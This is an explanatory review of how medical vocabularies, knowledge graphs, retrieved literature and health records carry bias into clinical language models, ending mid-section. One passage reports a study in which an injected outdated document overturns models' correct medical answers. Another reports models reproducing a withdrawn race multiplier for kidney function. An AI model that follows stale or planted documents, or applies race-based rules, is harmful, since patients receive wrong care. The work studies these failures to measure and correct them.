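# Bias inherited from medical knowledge bases and health records in clinical language models

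## How medical knowledge bases and patient records steer a clinical language model

A clinical language model is a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text) that people use for medical questions, notes or decisions. For example, it can list likely diagnoses from a short description of a woman with a fever and a cough. What the model learns in training stays fixed afterwards, so developers often supply outside material with the question, such as a medical vocabulary, research papers, the patient's own file, or other patients' files. This material often makes answers more accurate, but it also reflects the gaps and habits of the people and institutions that produced it. Where these affect men and women, or Black and White patients, differently, the difference can carry over into the model's diagnoses or treatment suggestions.

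The patient's file is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds notes, codes, test results and treatments. Doctors describe the same condition in different words, so medical vocabularies give each concept a code, a set of names and a place in a hierarchy. Hospitals code diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose ninth edition lists essential hypertension, the common form of high blood pressure, under code 401. SNOMED CT is a more detailed vocabulary for health records, with more than 360,000 concepts according to SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?*. It also defines concepts by their relationships to other concepts. For example, viral pneumonia has a "causative agent" link to virus and a "finding site" link to lung, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Overview*. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) joins these vocabularies and many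 others, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one identifier. Its current release covers about 3.53 million concepts from 195 source vocabularies, according to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

The viral pneumonia entry is a small piece of a knowledge graph, which stores medical facts as links between concepts. Lu, Goi and colleagues (2025), in *Biomedical Knowledge Graph*, define such a graph as G = (E, R, F), where E is a set of entities, R a set of relations and F a set of triples, each with a head, a relation and a tail, such as (viral pneumonia, causative agent, virus). Builders take triples from vocabularies, published papers and patient records. One team in the survey by Lu and colleagues built its graph from diseases, symptoms and personal attributes, such as sex and weight, extracted from medical records. A knowledge base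 can therefore be partly a summary of how doctors treated earlier patients.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant material and giving it to the model with the question. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the system first looks for the guideline that covers it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A retriever uses the query to select documents from the collection, a re-ranker sorts them by relevance, and the language model writes its answer from the query and the top few documents. Some retrievers match words. Others compare numerical representations of meaning, so a search for "cancer" can also find papers that use "neoplasm".

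### One note through DR.KNOWS

*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) describes DR.KNOWS, a system that retrieves paths through a knowledge graph instead of documents. It starts from a hospital progress note, which has four parts: what the patient reports, what staff measured, the physician's assessment, and a plan that lists the diagnoses under treatment. The language model receives the patient's report and the assessment, and its predictions are scored against the diagnoses in the plan.

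The patient in the paper's example is a woman with fever, cough and sepsis. Software first performs entity linking, matching words in the note to concepts in a vocabulary. It finds "fever", "cough", "sepsis" and "female". The patient's sex therefore becomes a starting point for the graph search, with its own neighbours, just like a symptom.

DR.KNOWS then collects the direct neighbours of each concept in a graph that uses the SNOMED CT part of the UMLS. The UMLS has 270 kinds of relation, too many for a useful search, so a physician cut them to the 107 most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of".

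To rank the paths, the system turns each concept into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and mixes in the vectors of its neighbours. It gives less weight to concepts such as "recent", which rarely lead to a disease. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) give the equations in an earlier version of the work, *Leveraging A Medical Knowledge Graph into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*. In the variant that did best in the 2025 tests, the score of a path depends on three vectors, which represent the text of the note, the list of concepts found in it, and the path. The system multiplies their entries together in every combination, applies a learned weight to each product and adds up the results. It keeps the N highest-scoring concepts, looks at their neighbours, and scores again. For the woman with sepsis, two steps lead to "Pneumonia and influenza" and "Respiratory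 distress syndrome".

Training adjusts the ranker's weights to raise the scores of paths that end in a diagnosis from the physician's plan and lower the scores of others. If physicians tended to miss a condition in one group of patients, the ranker would have few examples from which to learn the paths to that condition for that group, even if the graph were perfectly balanced.

Finally, DR.KNOWS adds the best paths to the prompt, with arrows between the concepts. The prompt includes instructions to act as a medical professional with a knowledge graph and to give the top three direct and indirect diagnoses, with reasoning. Fewer than 20 test notes had no path, and for these the model used only the note.

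Gao's team tested the prompts on notes from MIMIC-III, a public dataset of intensive care patients treated at one Boston medical centre from 2001 to 2012. They used T5, which they trained further on the task, and GPT-3.5, which they gave either no worked examples or a handful. In the table below, the concept F-score (0 to 100) combines the share of the physician's diagnoses that the model found with the share of its own suggestions that were right. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording with the physician's list.

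| Language model | F-score, note only | F-score, with paths | ROUGE-L, note only | ROUGE-L, with paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, further trained | 26.19 | 27.78 | 29.08 | 30.72 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 16.04 | 18.21 | 19.77 | 15.49 |
| GPT-3.5, three examples | 21.02 | 25.30 | 21.84 | 24.32 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 20.96 | 26.02 | 21.23 | 25.43 |

The paths helped, most clearly when GPT-3.5 also had worked examples, but all scores stayed low. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the gain may differ in current ones.

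On its own, the ranker raised the F-score on MIMIC-III from 21.13 to 25.20 compared with a plain concept extractor, but the share of correct diagnoses it recovered fell from 57% to 37%. The study reports these figures only for all patients combined, so it is unclear whether the ranker loses more correct diagnoses for some groups than for others.

Two medical professionals also compared GPT-3.5's output on 92 notes. They judged its reasoning correct in 55% of cases with paths and 50% without. Omissions of a diagnosis rose from 10% to 16% with paths, a change that could easily be chance (P = .16). In one case, a path ran from "drug allergy" to an allergy to a particular antihistamine, although the note stated that the patient had no known drug allergies. Another path in the same case correctly pointed to cirrhosis of the liver, but GPT-3.5 left it out. Supplied paths influence the model's answer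 but don't fully determine it, so a skewed path in the prompt does not necessarily produce a skewed answer.

Gao acknowledges that UMLS-based graphs may reflect the clinical fields and patient populations they draw on. Gao suggests selecting case-specific paths to mitigate this, but the study did not test whether that works.

*Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Vinh and colleagues, 2025) matches ICD-9 codes in MIMIC-III to PrimeKG, a large biomedical graph. GPT-4o checks the matches, picks the eight features most relevant to each disease, and prunes the paths between them. The team then trains smaller models on explanations that follow those paths. With 1,000 hospital visits for training, one model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops the disease above one who does not, so 0.5 is no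 better than guessing.) On records from another health system, AUROC was only about 0.52 to 0.53, even though accuracy improved a lot. GPT-4o's role complicates the study of bias, because if it favours features typical of one group, the result will look like evidence from the graph.

### Retrieved literature and retrieved records

Graph paths are one of three common ways to steer a clinical language model, and retrieved literature is another. Clinfo.ai, one of the systems that He and colleagues survey, answers medical questions using papers it finds through the search interface of the US National Library of Medicine's databases. Bias can come from what researchers studied and published, and from which papers the search returns when the query mentions a patient's sex or race.

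A system can also retrieve patient records. A long EHR may not fit in a prompt, so the system can search it for notes relevant to the question, such as an old allergy or a previous scan. It can also find past patients who resemble the present one and show the model what happened to them. If a woman with chest pain most resembles earlier women whom doctors sent home without a cardiac work-up, those records may lead the model to recommend sending her home too. Although the records would accurately describe what happened to the earlier patients, they would be a poor guide to her care.

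### When a difference between patients is a bias

Bias here means an unjustified difference between patient groups in what the model recommends. The bias is inherited if it comes from a source supplied to the model, and the model's own if it appears even without a source. A difference counts as bias only if it is unjustified, because there are good medical reasons to treat some patients differently.

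A doctor will usually order a pregnancy test for a 24-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain, because an ectopic pregnancy can kill her, but not for a man with the same pain. A model should do the same. Rating a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's for the same broken leg has no such justification. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite a study of White trainee doctors in which half believed false claims about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

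Whether a detail about a patient is relevant depends on the clinical decision. Ancestry, for example, may reasonably raise the suspicion of sickle cell disease before any blood test, but it is no reason to give less morphine to someone in a sickle cell crisis. Auditors do best to decide which details are relevant to each decision before they see any results. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Instability Floors* with a register that records, for each pairing of a patient attribute with a clinical task, which direction of difference is clinically defensible. They exclude pairs with a defensible difference from claims of bias.

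Treating all patients the same can also be unsafe. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 took equal treatment as the standard. They propose two separate measures: difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups when the facts call for it, and contextual awareness, the ability to do so only when the facts call for it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may score poorly on such tests because they fall back on equal treatment as the simpler rule. Prompting them to identify the relevant differences before deciding improved results on four benchmarks. These are general tests, but in a clinic the same shortcut would mean not offering a pregnancy test to a patient who needs one. The grading instructions in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual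 evaluation of medical answers, count as faults both stereotyping and advice that is unsafe for a patient because of age, sex or pregnancy.

Deleting every personal detail from a note before the model reads it is not an adequate fix for bias. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of sexual orientation and religion in medical questions, points out that some of these details matter for care, and that a model can often infer the missing ones from family history or the style of the narrative.

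### The counterfactual test

Researchers use counterfactual tests to find out whether a detail about a patient changes the model's answer. They change one detail, such as race, keep the clinical facts fixed, and compare the answers. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used case descriptions with placeholders for sex and pronouns to create a male, a female and a neutral version of each case.

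*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, first with no added description and then with each of six opening phrases that named a race and a sex. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This rate is hard to read as a measure of bias because each comparison was between a question with an added phrase and the same question without one, so a change might reflect the added text as much as the group it named. The phrase also gave an age, 45 by default, even when the case concerned a newborn.

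There is a more basic problem, which is that language models change their answers when nothing has changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each under identical conditions. On their main model, 8.7% of paired runs disagreed, from 2.2% for escalation to intensive care up to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. They call this rate the instability floor, and for a yes-or-no decision they derive how it relates to the share of answers that flip when the patient's description changes:

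expected flip rate = ½(f₀ + f₁) + δ²

Here f₀ and f₁ are the floors for the two versions of the patient, and δ is the real difference in the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model recommends an opioid 60% of the time for one patient and 50% of the time for the other. The floors are 48% and 50%, which average 49%, and the ten-point gap between the patients adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, to the flip rate. The direction of the flips shows the gap more clearly. In 100 pairs of answers, about 30 would give the opioid only to the first patient and about 20 only to the second. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, and a test should also count which way the answers move.

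How a test signals identity also matters. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that swapping a descriptor tests only whether the model responds to those words, not what would have happened if the patient had belonged to another group. An explicit label may also make a model's responses more cautious than a name would. Young and Matthews tried both labels and names on pain cases in two studies, the larger of which covered 24 configurations of 17 models. In that study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions are less reassuring, because the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more, with the same White male reference patient receiving the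 high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

Those models worked from the case alone, so the result bears on the models' own bias. To measure inherited bias, researchers need to run both versions of the patient with and without the source, and see whether the gap between the two versions grows when the source is present. Even then, a word swap can miss bias already written into the record. If a doctor wrote a sceptical note about a Black patient, changing "Black" to "White" leaves the scepticism in place, and it affects both versions equally. The test would find no difference even though the note had done harm.

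### Where skew can enter

In the order in which a system like DR.KNOWS runs, with the equivalent points for literature and records, skew can enter through:

1. The patient's note, through its wording, the tests that nobody ordered and the symptoms that nobody wrote down.
2. Entity linking, when the software misses a phrase or matches it to the wrong concept.
3. The vocabulary. Essentially all UMLS concepts come from its source vocabularies, as the National Library of Medicine explains, so a condition missing from all of them will generally be missing from the UMLS too.
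4. The stored material: links in the graph, papers in the collection, or the care that past patients received.
5. Search and ranking, where the patient's sex or race may form part of the query and the ranker may have learned from past diagnoses.
6. The prompt, which has room for only a few of the retrieved items.
7. The model's answer, which may follow a bad item, ignore a good one, or add a bias of the model's own.

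## What medical vocabularies and guidelines omit, mislabel or carry over

Entity linking can only find concepts that the vocabulary contains, and the model then receives whatever names and facts are attached to them. A curated source can therefore mislead a clinical language model if it lacks a condition, gives it a wrong or demeaning name, or still contains advice that experts have withdrawn. Researchers have measured the harm that outdated medical advice causes through language models, but the harm from missing concepts and bad names is only inferred from how these systems work.

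### Conditions without a code

Haffer and Thun (2024), in *Incorrect and Sex-Inconsistent Mapping of Disorders*, looked for sex-related gaps in ICD-10, its successor ICD-11, and the Global Patient Set, a free subset of SNOMED CT. They chose which conditions to check by consulting 12 doctors, midwives and nurses and searching the literature. For premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe mood disturbance before menstruation, ICD-10 has only the code for premenstrual tension syndrome (N94.3), so a system that works from ICD-10 codes can't tell the two conditions apart. ICD-11 has added a separate code for the disorder, GA34.41.

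A search of ICD-10 and the Global Patient Set found no code for female genital mutilation, which affects about 200 million women. ICD-11 now has a group for it, GC51. If a patient's note mentions both the mutilation and a urinary infection, but the vocabulary has a concept only for the infection, the graph search starts from the infection and collects its usual causes. The prompt still looks complete because it contains retrieved paths, but none of them starts from the mutilation.

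When a concept is missing, the model can still use the note and may have learned the connection in training, so the patient mostly loses the help of retrieved paths. Those paths brought modest gains in Gao's tests of DR.KNOWS, which gives a rough idea of what such a patient might lose. But the gains are averages over all patients, and Haffer and Thun did not test a language model.

Some medical vocabularies have no single code for certain conditions. To record depression after childbirth in ICD-11, a doctor combines a code for mental disorders associated with pregnancy (6E2x) with one for depression. Software that exchanges health records often accepts only one code per field, so the record loses either the pregnancy or the depression. SNOMED CT avoids this by having a single concept for postpartum depression (58703003).

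Because the UMLS joins many vocabularies, one can fill a gap in another. For example, the Read codes, an older British vocabulary, have no code for "transgender", as Lawrence explained to a user in NHS Scotland in *Do you have any guidance on transgender coding*. SNOMED CT has the code 12271241000119109, "Transgender identity". Gaps therefore matter most in systems that rely on a single vocabulary, such as Wang, Vinh and colleagues' system, which starts from ICD-9 codes.

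### Names that turn an identity into a disorder

The best-documented case of bad labeling also concerns transgender people. In *Transphobia, encoded*, Ram, Kronk and colleagues (2022) examined the terms in SNOMED CT and in ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10. They argue that the terms treat being transgender as an illness, leave no room for nonbinary patients, and include derogatory and outmoded language. They base this critique on their personal experiences and do not measure harm.

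Baumgartner (2023) compiled the codes that researchers use to find transgender patients in health records. The table shows some of them and what has changed since.

| Vocabulary and code | Name | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-9, 302.5 | Trans-sexualism, with subtypes such as "with homosexual history" (302.52) | ICD-10 replaced it, but older records still contain it |
| ICD-10, F64.0 | Transsexualism | ICD-11 deleted it as a disorder and has "gender incongruence" (HA6x) |
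| SNOMED CT, 87991007 | Gender identity disorder | Proposed for removal or for a move out of the disorders |
| SNOMED CT, 407374003 | Transsexual | "Transgender identity" is available as a finding, not a disease |

The proposal for SNOMED CT comes from SNOMED International's *Updates on Trans-Related Diagnostics*, an undated online discussion that records no decision. One contributor explains that many of the terms came into SNOMED CT from the Read codes in 2001. Another compared a list of proposed concepts with the existing vocabulary and found that "sexual gender dysphoria" led to ring chromosome Y syndrome, a rare genetic condition. Entity linking software could make the same match.

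Older terms can remain in use after newer ones are added. The US edition of SNOMED CT now includes "Identifies as transgender woman", but AutoICD API, an unofficial code look-up service, lists its ICD-10-CM equivalent as the diagnosis code F64.0. A program that used this mapping to convert a doctor's SNOMED CT entry into a billing code would record a statement about identity as a diagnosis. A 2026 review by Glover, *Misrepresentation of Female and Gender-Diverse Patients in the ICD and SNOMED CT*, concludes that outdated and pathologizing terms persist in both systems despite extensive updates.

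If clinical software links "transgender" to "Gender identity disorder", that name can enter the prompt as one of a patient's diagnoses, and a graph search from it may bring in other mental disorders. The model might then attribute a transgender woman's chest tightness to anxiety. The National Academies' *Sex and Gender Identification and Implications for Disability Evaluation* (2024) cites evidence that some clinicians make a similar mistake by attributing unrelated medical problems to a patient's gender identity. These vocabulary studies did not test whether the label leads models to make such mistakes. A counterfactual test could replace the old label with "Transgender identity".

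Haffer and Thun also criticize labels that tie a condition to one sex. In ICD-11, the description of benign breast disease (GB20) implies a female patient, although men get it too. ICD-11 also has separate codes for "female sexual arousal dysfunction" (HA01.0) and "male erectile dysfunction" (HA01.1), even though SNOMED CT has a concept for clitoral erection. These labels could make a graph less useful for a man with a breast lump, for example, but Haffer and Thun did not test this with a model.

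### The race multiplier in kidney function

An outdated rule can do more damage than a bad name because it gives the model a conclusion. One example involves the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. A widely used 1999 equation raised the estimate for Black patients on the grounds that they had more muscle on average, a justification that *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* calls a misconception.

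The 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) kept a race term. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, give its form:

eGFR = μ × min(Scr/α, 1)^β₁ × max(Scr/α, 1)^β₂ × γ^age × δ [if female] × ε [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level, α is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to patient data. The last constant, ε, was 1.159. For a 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL, the equation gives an eGFR of about 18 if he is not Black and 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, if he is. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the eGFR falls to 20, so a Black man would not qualify with the same blood test results that would qualify a White man.

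In September 2021 a task force of two US kidney organizations told all US laboratories to remove the race modifier immediately, according to ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021). The task force recommended a new CKD-EPI equation without race. The developers removed the 1.159 modifier and refitted the other constants to the data, so the estimate for the man in the example is now about 19.3, whatever his race. In a US survey sample from 2017–2018, the switch raised the share of Black adults with a low eGFR from 6.8% to 9.7% and lowered the share of White adults from 8.5% to 6.4%, according to *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates*.

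The old equation harmed Black patients even where no language model was involved. The US transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022 and, from January 2023, had transplant programmes restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had had their waiting time corrected, and the policy was associated with more transplants for Black patients, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*.

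Removing race from the eGFR equation can also have drawbacks. Doctors use eGFR to set doses of some cancer drugs, so a lower estimate may mean a smaller dose or exclusion from a trial. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black trial participants in which up to 18% received a different recommendation for a given drug depending on whether the equation included race. But *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, a study of 300 Black patients, found a minimal effect on drug dosing and eligibility.

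Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, count at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed these variables from tools for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies kept them in tools for thoracic surgery and for fracture risk in osteoporosis, because removing them would have reduced accuracy too much for underserved patients.

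Race-specific standards for lung function compare Black patients with a lower "normal", so a doctor may miss disease. But the same lower standard can keep a healthy Black applicant from failing a breathing test for a job, which is why US workplace rules for cotton dust required a race adjustment in 1978.

The current standard, GLI-Global, uses one average for everyone. It still makes an assumption about the cause of the gap. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured how far it moves the expected value for Black adults from the old Black standard towards the White one:

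φ = (GLI-Global value − old Black value) / (old White value − old Black value)

The result was about 0.62, so using the new standard amounts to assuming that 62% of the gap comes from harmful exposures, such as pollution, and that the rest is normal variation. If the true share is higher, the standard will still miss some disease in Black patients.

### Why a search still finds the old equation

After guideline writers withdraw a rule, the papers that contain it remain in the literature. The test in *Contradictions in Context* (2025) used about 400,000 PubMed documents from 1975 to 2025, which contain both outdated and current advice. New papers can also repeat old advice, so keeping only recent papers would not remove all of it. A review from January 2025, *Kidney function estimation equations*, describes the 2009 equation, which includes race, as "presently recommended" by an international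 guideline group, although that group's guidelines now advise against using race.

Retrievers that compare meaning have trouble distinguishing the versions. They often use cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors for two texts point in the same direction. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions score almost the same against a question about it. Passages on the 2009 and 2021 kidney equations may be just as hard to tell apart, since both cover creatinine, age and sex. *ARCagent* (2026) notes that standard RAG returns the most relevant passage without warning that another guideline conflicts with it.

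A patient's own record can also contain race-adjusted values. Before 2021, laboratory reports typically gave two eGFR values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, the chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026). If a system retrieves an old report to judge whether a Black patient's kidneys are getting worse, it may compare a 2019 value that was raised for race with a 2026 value that was not, and find a decline that is partly due to the change in formula.

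What counts as outdated also depends on the country. Most Dutch laboratories still use the 2009 equation but treat everyone as non-Black, because the law forbids recording race in health records. *Comparison of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations on prediction of mortality* explains that the 2021 equation overestimates kidney function in Europeans even more than the 2009 equation does, so its use in Europe is discouraged. A search that always ranked the newest US guidance first would therefore give a Dutch doctor an unsuitable equation.

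### Whether models repeat withdrawn rules

A team led by Stanford researchers found that popular chatbots repeated debunked ideas about Black patients and sometimes made up race-based equations (Fortune, 2023). Han and colleagues have since measured the size of the race adjustment in three models. They created 20,000 imaginary patients with random age, sex, creatinine and race (Black or White), asked each model to estimate every patient's eGFR, and fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers, which gave a value of ε for each model.

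| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | An eGFR of 18 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 18.1 |

GPT-4 reproduced the withdrawn adjustment almost exactly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a larger one, and Gemini made almost no adjustment. The researchers supplied no documents, so the bias came from the models themselves. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the results may not hold for current ones, but Gemini's result shows that the bias was avoidable even then.

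Models also give outdated answers on subjects unrelated to race. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the outdated advice 15% of the time. Accuracy fell steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff, perhaps because less text exists about recent guidelines. Adding search tools changed the results by between −3% and +14%, so it did not reliably solve the problem.

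Retrieving outdated guidance can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them medical. One is the former advice to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump well. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly on its own, added one document with the old advice, and counted how many answers became wrong. For GPT-5.5, 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%) became wrong.

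When the prompt included the old document, 30% of correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model became wrong. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Four open models followed matching up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they could use evidence but were poor at judging whether it still applied.

An outdated document about beta-blockers misleads a model about patients of every race, but the 2009 kidney equation would raise estimated kidney function only for Black patients, so the same failure would create a gap between groups. This is still an inference, because Han and colleagues supplied no documents and Ahmed and colleagues report rates only for medical advice as a whole. A test that changes only the patient's race, run with and without the old equation in the prompt, could measure the effect, but only on a model that does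 not already apply the equation's multiplier for Black patients. GPT-4 might show just as large a gap without the document, in which case the test would wrongly suggest that the old equation is harmless.

Some questions depend on old documents, so deleting them all would not fully solve the problem. A transplant programme that wants to restore a patient's lost waiting time, for example, needs to know how laboratories calculated eGFR in 2019. In a further experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept 50 old documents unchanged and varied only the date of the question. The date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47.

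## How uneven links in a knowledge graph skew diagnostic suggestions

A disease can have its own code and an accurate name but still be hard for a graph search to reach if few facts connect it to anything else. Builders of knowledge graphs can only include links that someone has studied, so a disease with a long research history collects links to genes, symptoms and drugs, while a neglected one may have only a handful. In Hetionet, a graph that combines 29 public data sources, breast cancer has 1,159 links, more than any other disease (Bonner, Kirik and colleagues, 2021, *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*). Fallopian tube cancer has 29, and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, a disease of the cornea, has 22.

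Some of this gap reflects how common the diseases are. Fallopian tube cancer has an incidence of only about 0.4 per 100,000 women, and a doctor should rank a rare disease below a common one if the evidence for both is equal. But link counts are a poor measure of how common a disease is. Cancers dominate Hetionet's links, although most people who see a doctor don't have cancer. Link counts also don't divide neatly by sex, since breast cancer and fallopian tube cancer both mainly affect women. A gap between patient groups appears when researchers have neglected a disease that is concentrated in one group.

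Links in the UMLS are also unevenly distributed. *LogosKG* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a UMLS graph with 407,000 concepts and 3.4 million links. Concepts in this graph have about 17 links on average, counting each link for both concepts it joins, but the highly connected ones have about 33,000 neighbours each.

### Two diseases that fit equally well

The simplest way to rank diseases with a graph is to count the paths from the patient's findings to each disease. As an invented example, suppose a patient has six findings, and diseases A and B each cause five of them. Researchers have studied A for decades, so the graph contains all five of its links but only two of B's.

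| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's findings that the disease really causes | 5 | 5 |
| Direct links to those findings in the graph | 5 | 2 |
| Paths to those findings through one other concept | 12 | 1 |
| Total paths | 17 | 3 |
| All findings that the graph lists for the disease | 50 | 4 |
| Direct links as a share of listed findings | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Disease A has five direct links to the patient's findings, and disease B has two. Counting longer paths widens the gap, because A also links to complications that share those findings. The resulting ranking is wrong even though every link in the graph is true. If the prompt has room for five diseases, and four others have between 4 and 16 paths, the language model never receives B.

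Dividing each disease's score by the number of findings the graph lists for it doesn't correct the skew. B then scores 0.50 and A scores 0.10, although the two fit equally well, because A has been studied longer and has more findings listed. No formula based only on the recorded links can distinguish a finding that B doesn't cause from one that nobody has checked.

DR.KNOWS scores paths instead of counting them, so one strong match can outweigh several weak ones. But it then combines the scores of all paths leading to a concept, and if it adds them, a well-connected disease still has an advantage because more paths lead to it. Gao reports accuracy for all diagnoses together, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

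### Scores that follow the number of links

DR.KNOWS mixes the vectors of neighbouring concepts with a graph neural network, as many other systems do. In a common version, the graph convolutional network, the new vector for concept i is:

new hᵢ = σ(b + Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢ × dⱼ))

Here hⱼ is the vector of neighbour j, dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours that i and j have, W and b are learned values, and σ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The division limits the advantage of well-connected concepts but doesn't remove it. If all the neighbours were alike, the sum would be proportional to 100/√100 = 10 for a concept with 100 neighbours and to 4/√4 = 2 for one with 4. Before adding b and applying σ, the first vector would be five times as long. Some systems score a possible link by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results, so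 a longer vector can produce a higher score. The vectors of real neighbours differ and partly cancel out, which reduces the effect, and training can also offset it.

Concepts with few links are also at a disadvantage because the network has less information about them. Bonner and colleagues cite several studies in which graph neural networks learned poorer vectors for such concepts and made more mistakes on them.

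Their own experiments used a different family of methods and a different task, predicting which genes play a role in a disease. Their main method, TransE, learns a vector for each entity and each relation. It gives a triple a high score if the head vector plus the relation vector lands close to the tail vector:

score = −‖h + r − t‖

TransE gave higher scores to genes with more links for all 137 diseases in Hetionet. When some known gene–disease links were hidden to test whether TransE could recover them, the correct gene ranked about 301st on average if it had more than 1,000 links, and about 4,354th if it had fewer than 200. Four other methods and two other graphs produced a similar correlation between link counts and scores.

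To check that the links themselves mattered, the team took the gene that TransE rated least likely for both breast cancer and Fuchs dystrophy. They added random, biologically meaningless links to this gene, which had only one, and retrained the model. The gene then ranked near the top for both diseases.

The scores depended on how many links the candidate gene had, but apparently not on how many the disease in the query had. In diagnosis the candidates are diseases, so the same effect would move well-studied diseases up the list. This is an inference from experiments on gene and drug prediction, which did not involve patients or a clinical language model.

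### Separating the shape of a graph from its meaning

A high score for a well-connected concept could still be right if its links carry useful biological information. In *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery*, Sosa, Neculae and colleagues (2024) tested how much prediction methods use that information when they suggest new uses for existing drugs. They scrambled the relations in two graphs, so that "binds" might become "upregulates", but left the "treats" links intact. This kept the shape of the graphs but destroyed much of their meaning, so a method that relied on meaning should do much worse.

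One graph, GNBR, consists of links that software extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. The other is part of Hetionet. The team ran the test on the full graphs and again after cutting each to a quarter of its triples, removing mostly those that involved highly connected entities. The table shows how much performance fell when they scrambled the relations.

| Graph and method | Loss in the full graph | Loss in the thinned graph |
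|---|---|---|
| GNBR, RotatE | 2% | 22% |
| GNBR, TransE | 16% | 30% |
| Hetionet, RotatE | 23% | 60% |
| Hetionet, TransE | 34% | 75% |

RotatE, which generally performed better than TransE, lost almost no performance when the relations in the full GNBR graph were made meaningless, so it must have relied mainly on which entities had links and barely on what those links meant. Randomly thinning the graphs raised its losses only to 7% in GNBR and 28% in Hetionet, so the smaller size of the graph doesn't explain most of the change. In a clinical graph, a method that ignored relations would treat a drug that relieves a disease and a drug that worsens it as the same kind of evidence.

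The team also replaced the relations with a single word, "relates", and this hurt performance about as much whether or not the graph was thinned. If thinning forced the methods to rely on the relations' meaning, as suggested above, erasing that meaning should have hurt more on the thinned graphs. Part of the effect in the table may instead come from false relations misleading the methods. Thinning is also a doubtful remedy because, as Sosa and colleagues acknowledge, it throws away true facts.

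### Why answers changed when the graph had no demographic concepts

Uneven links disadvantage patients with neglected diseases whatever their notes say about race or sex, but those details can also change a graph-based system's answers directly. In *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2023) took 100 case descriptions from US medical licensing questions. Two medical experts confirmed that the answers did not depend on the patient's sex, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The team then added these details and typical names, alone and in combination, to produce 16,700 questions. They compared each answer with the answer to the same question without demographic details.

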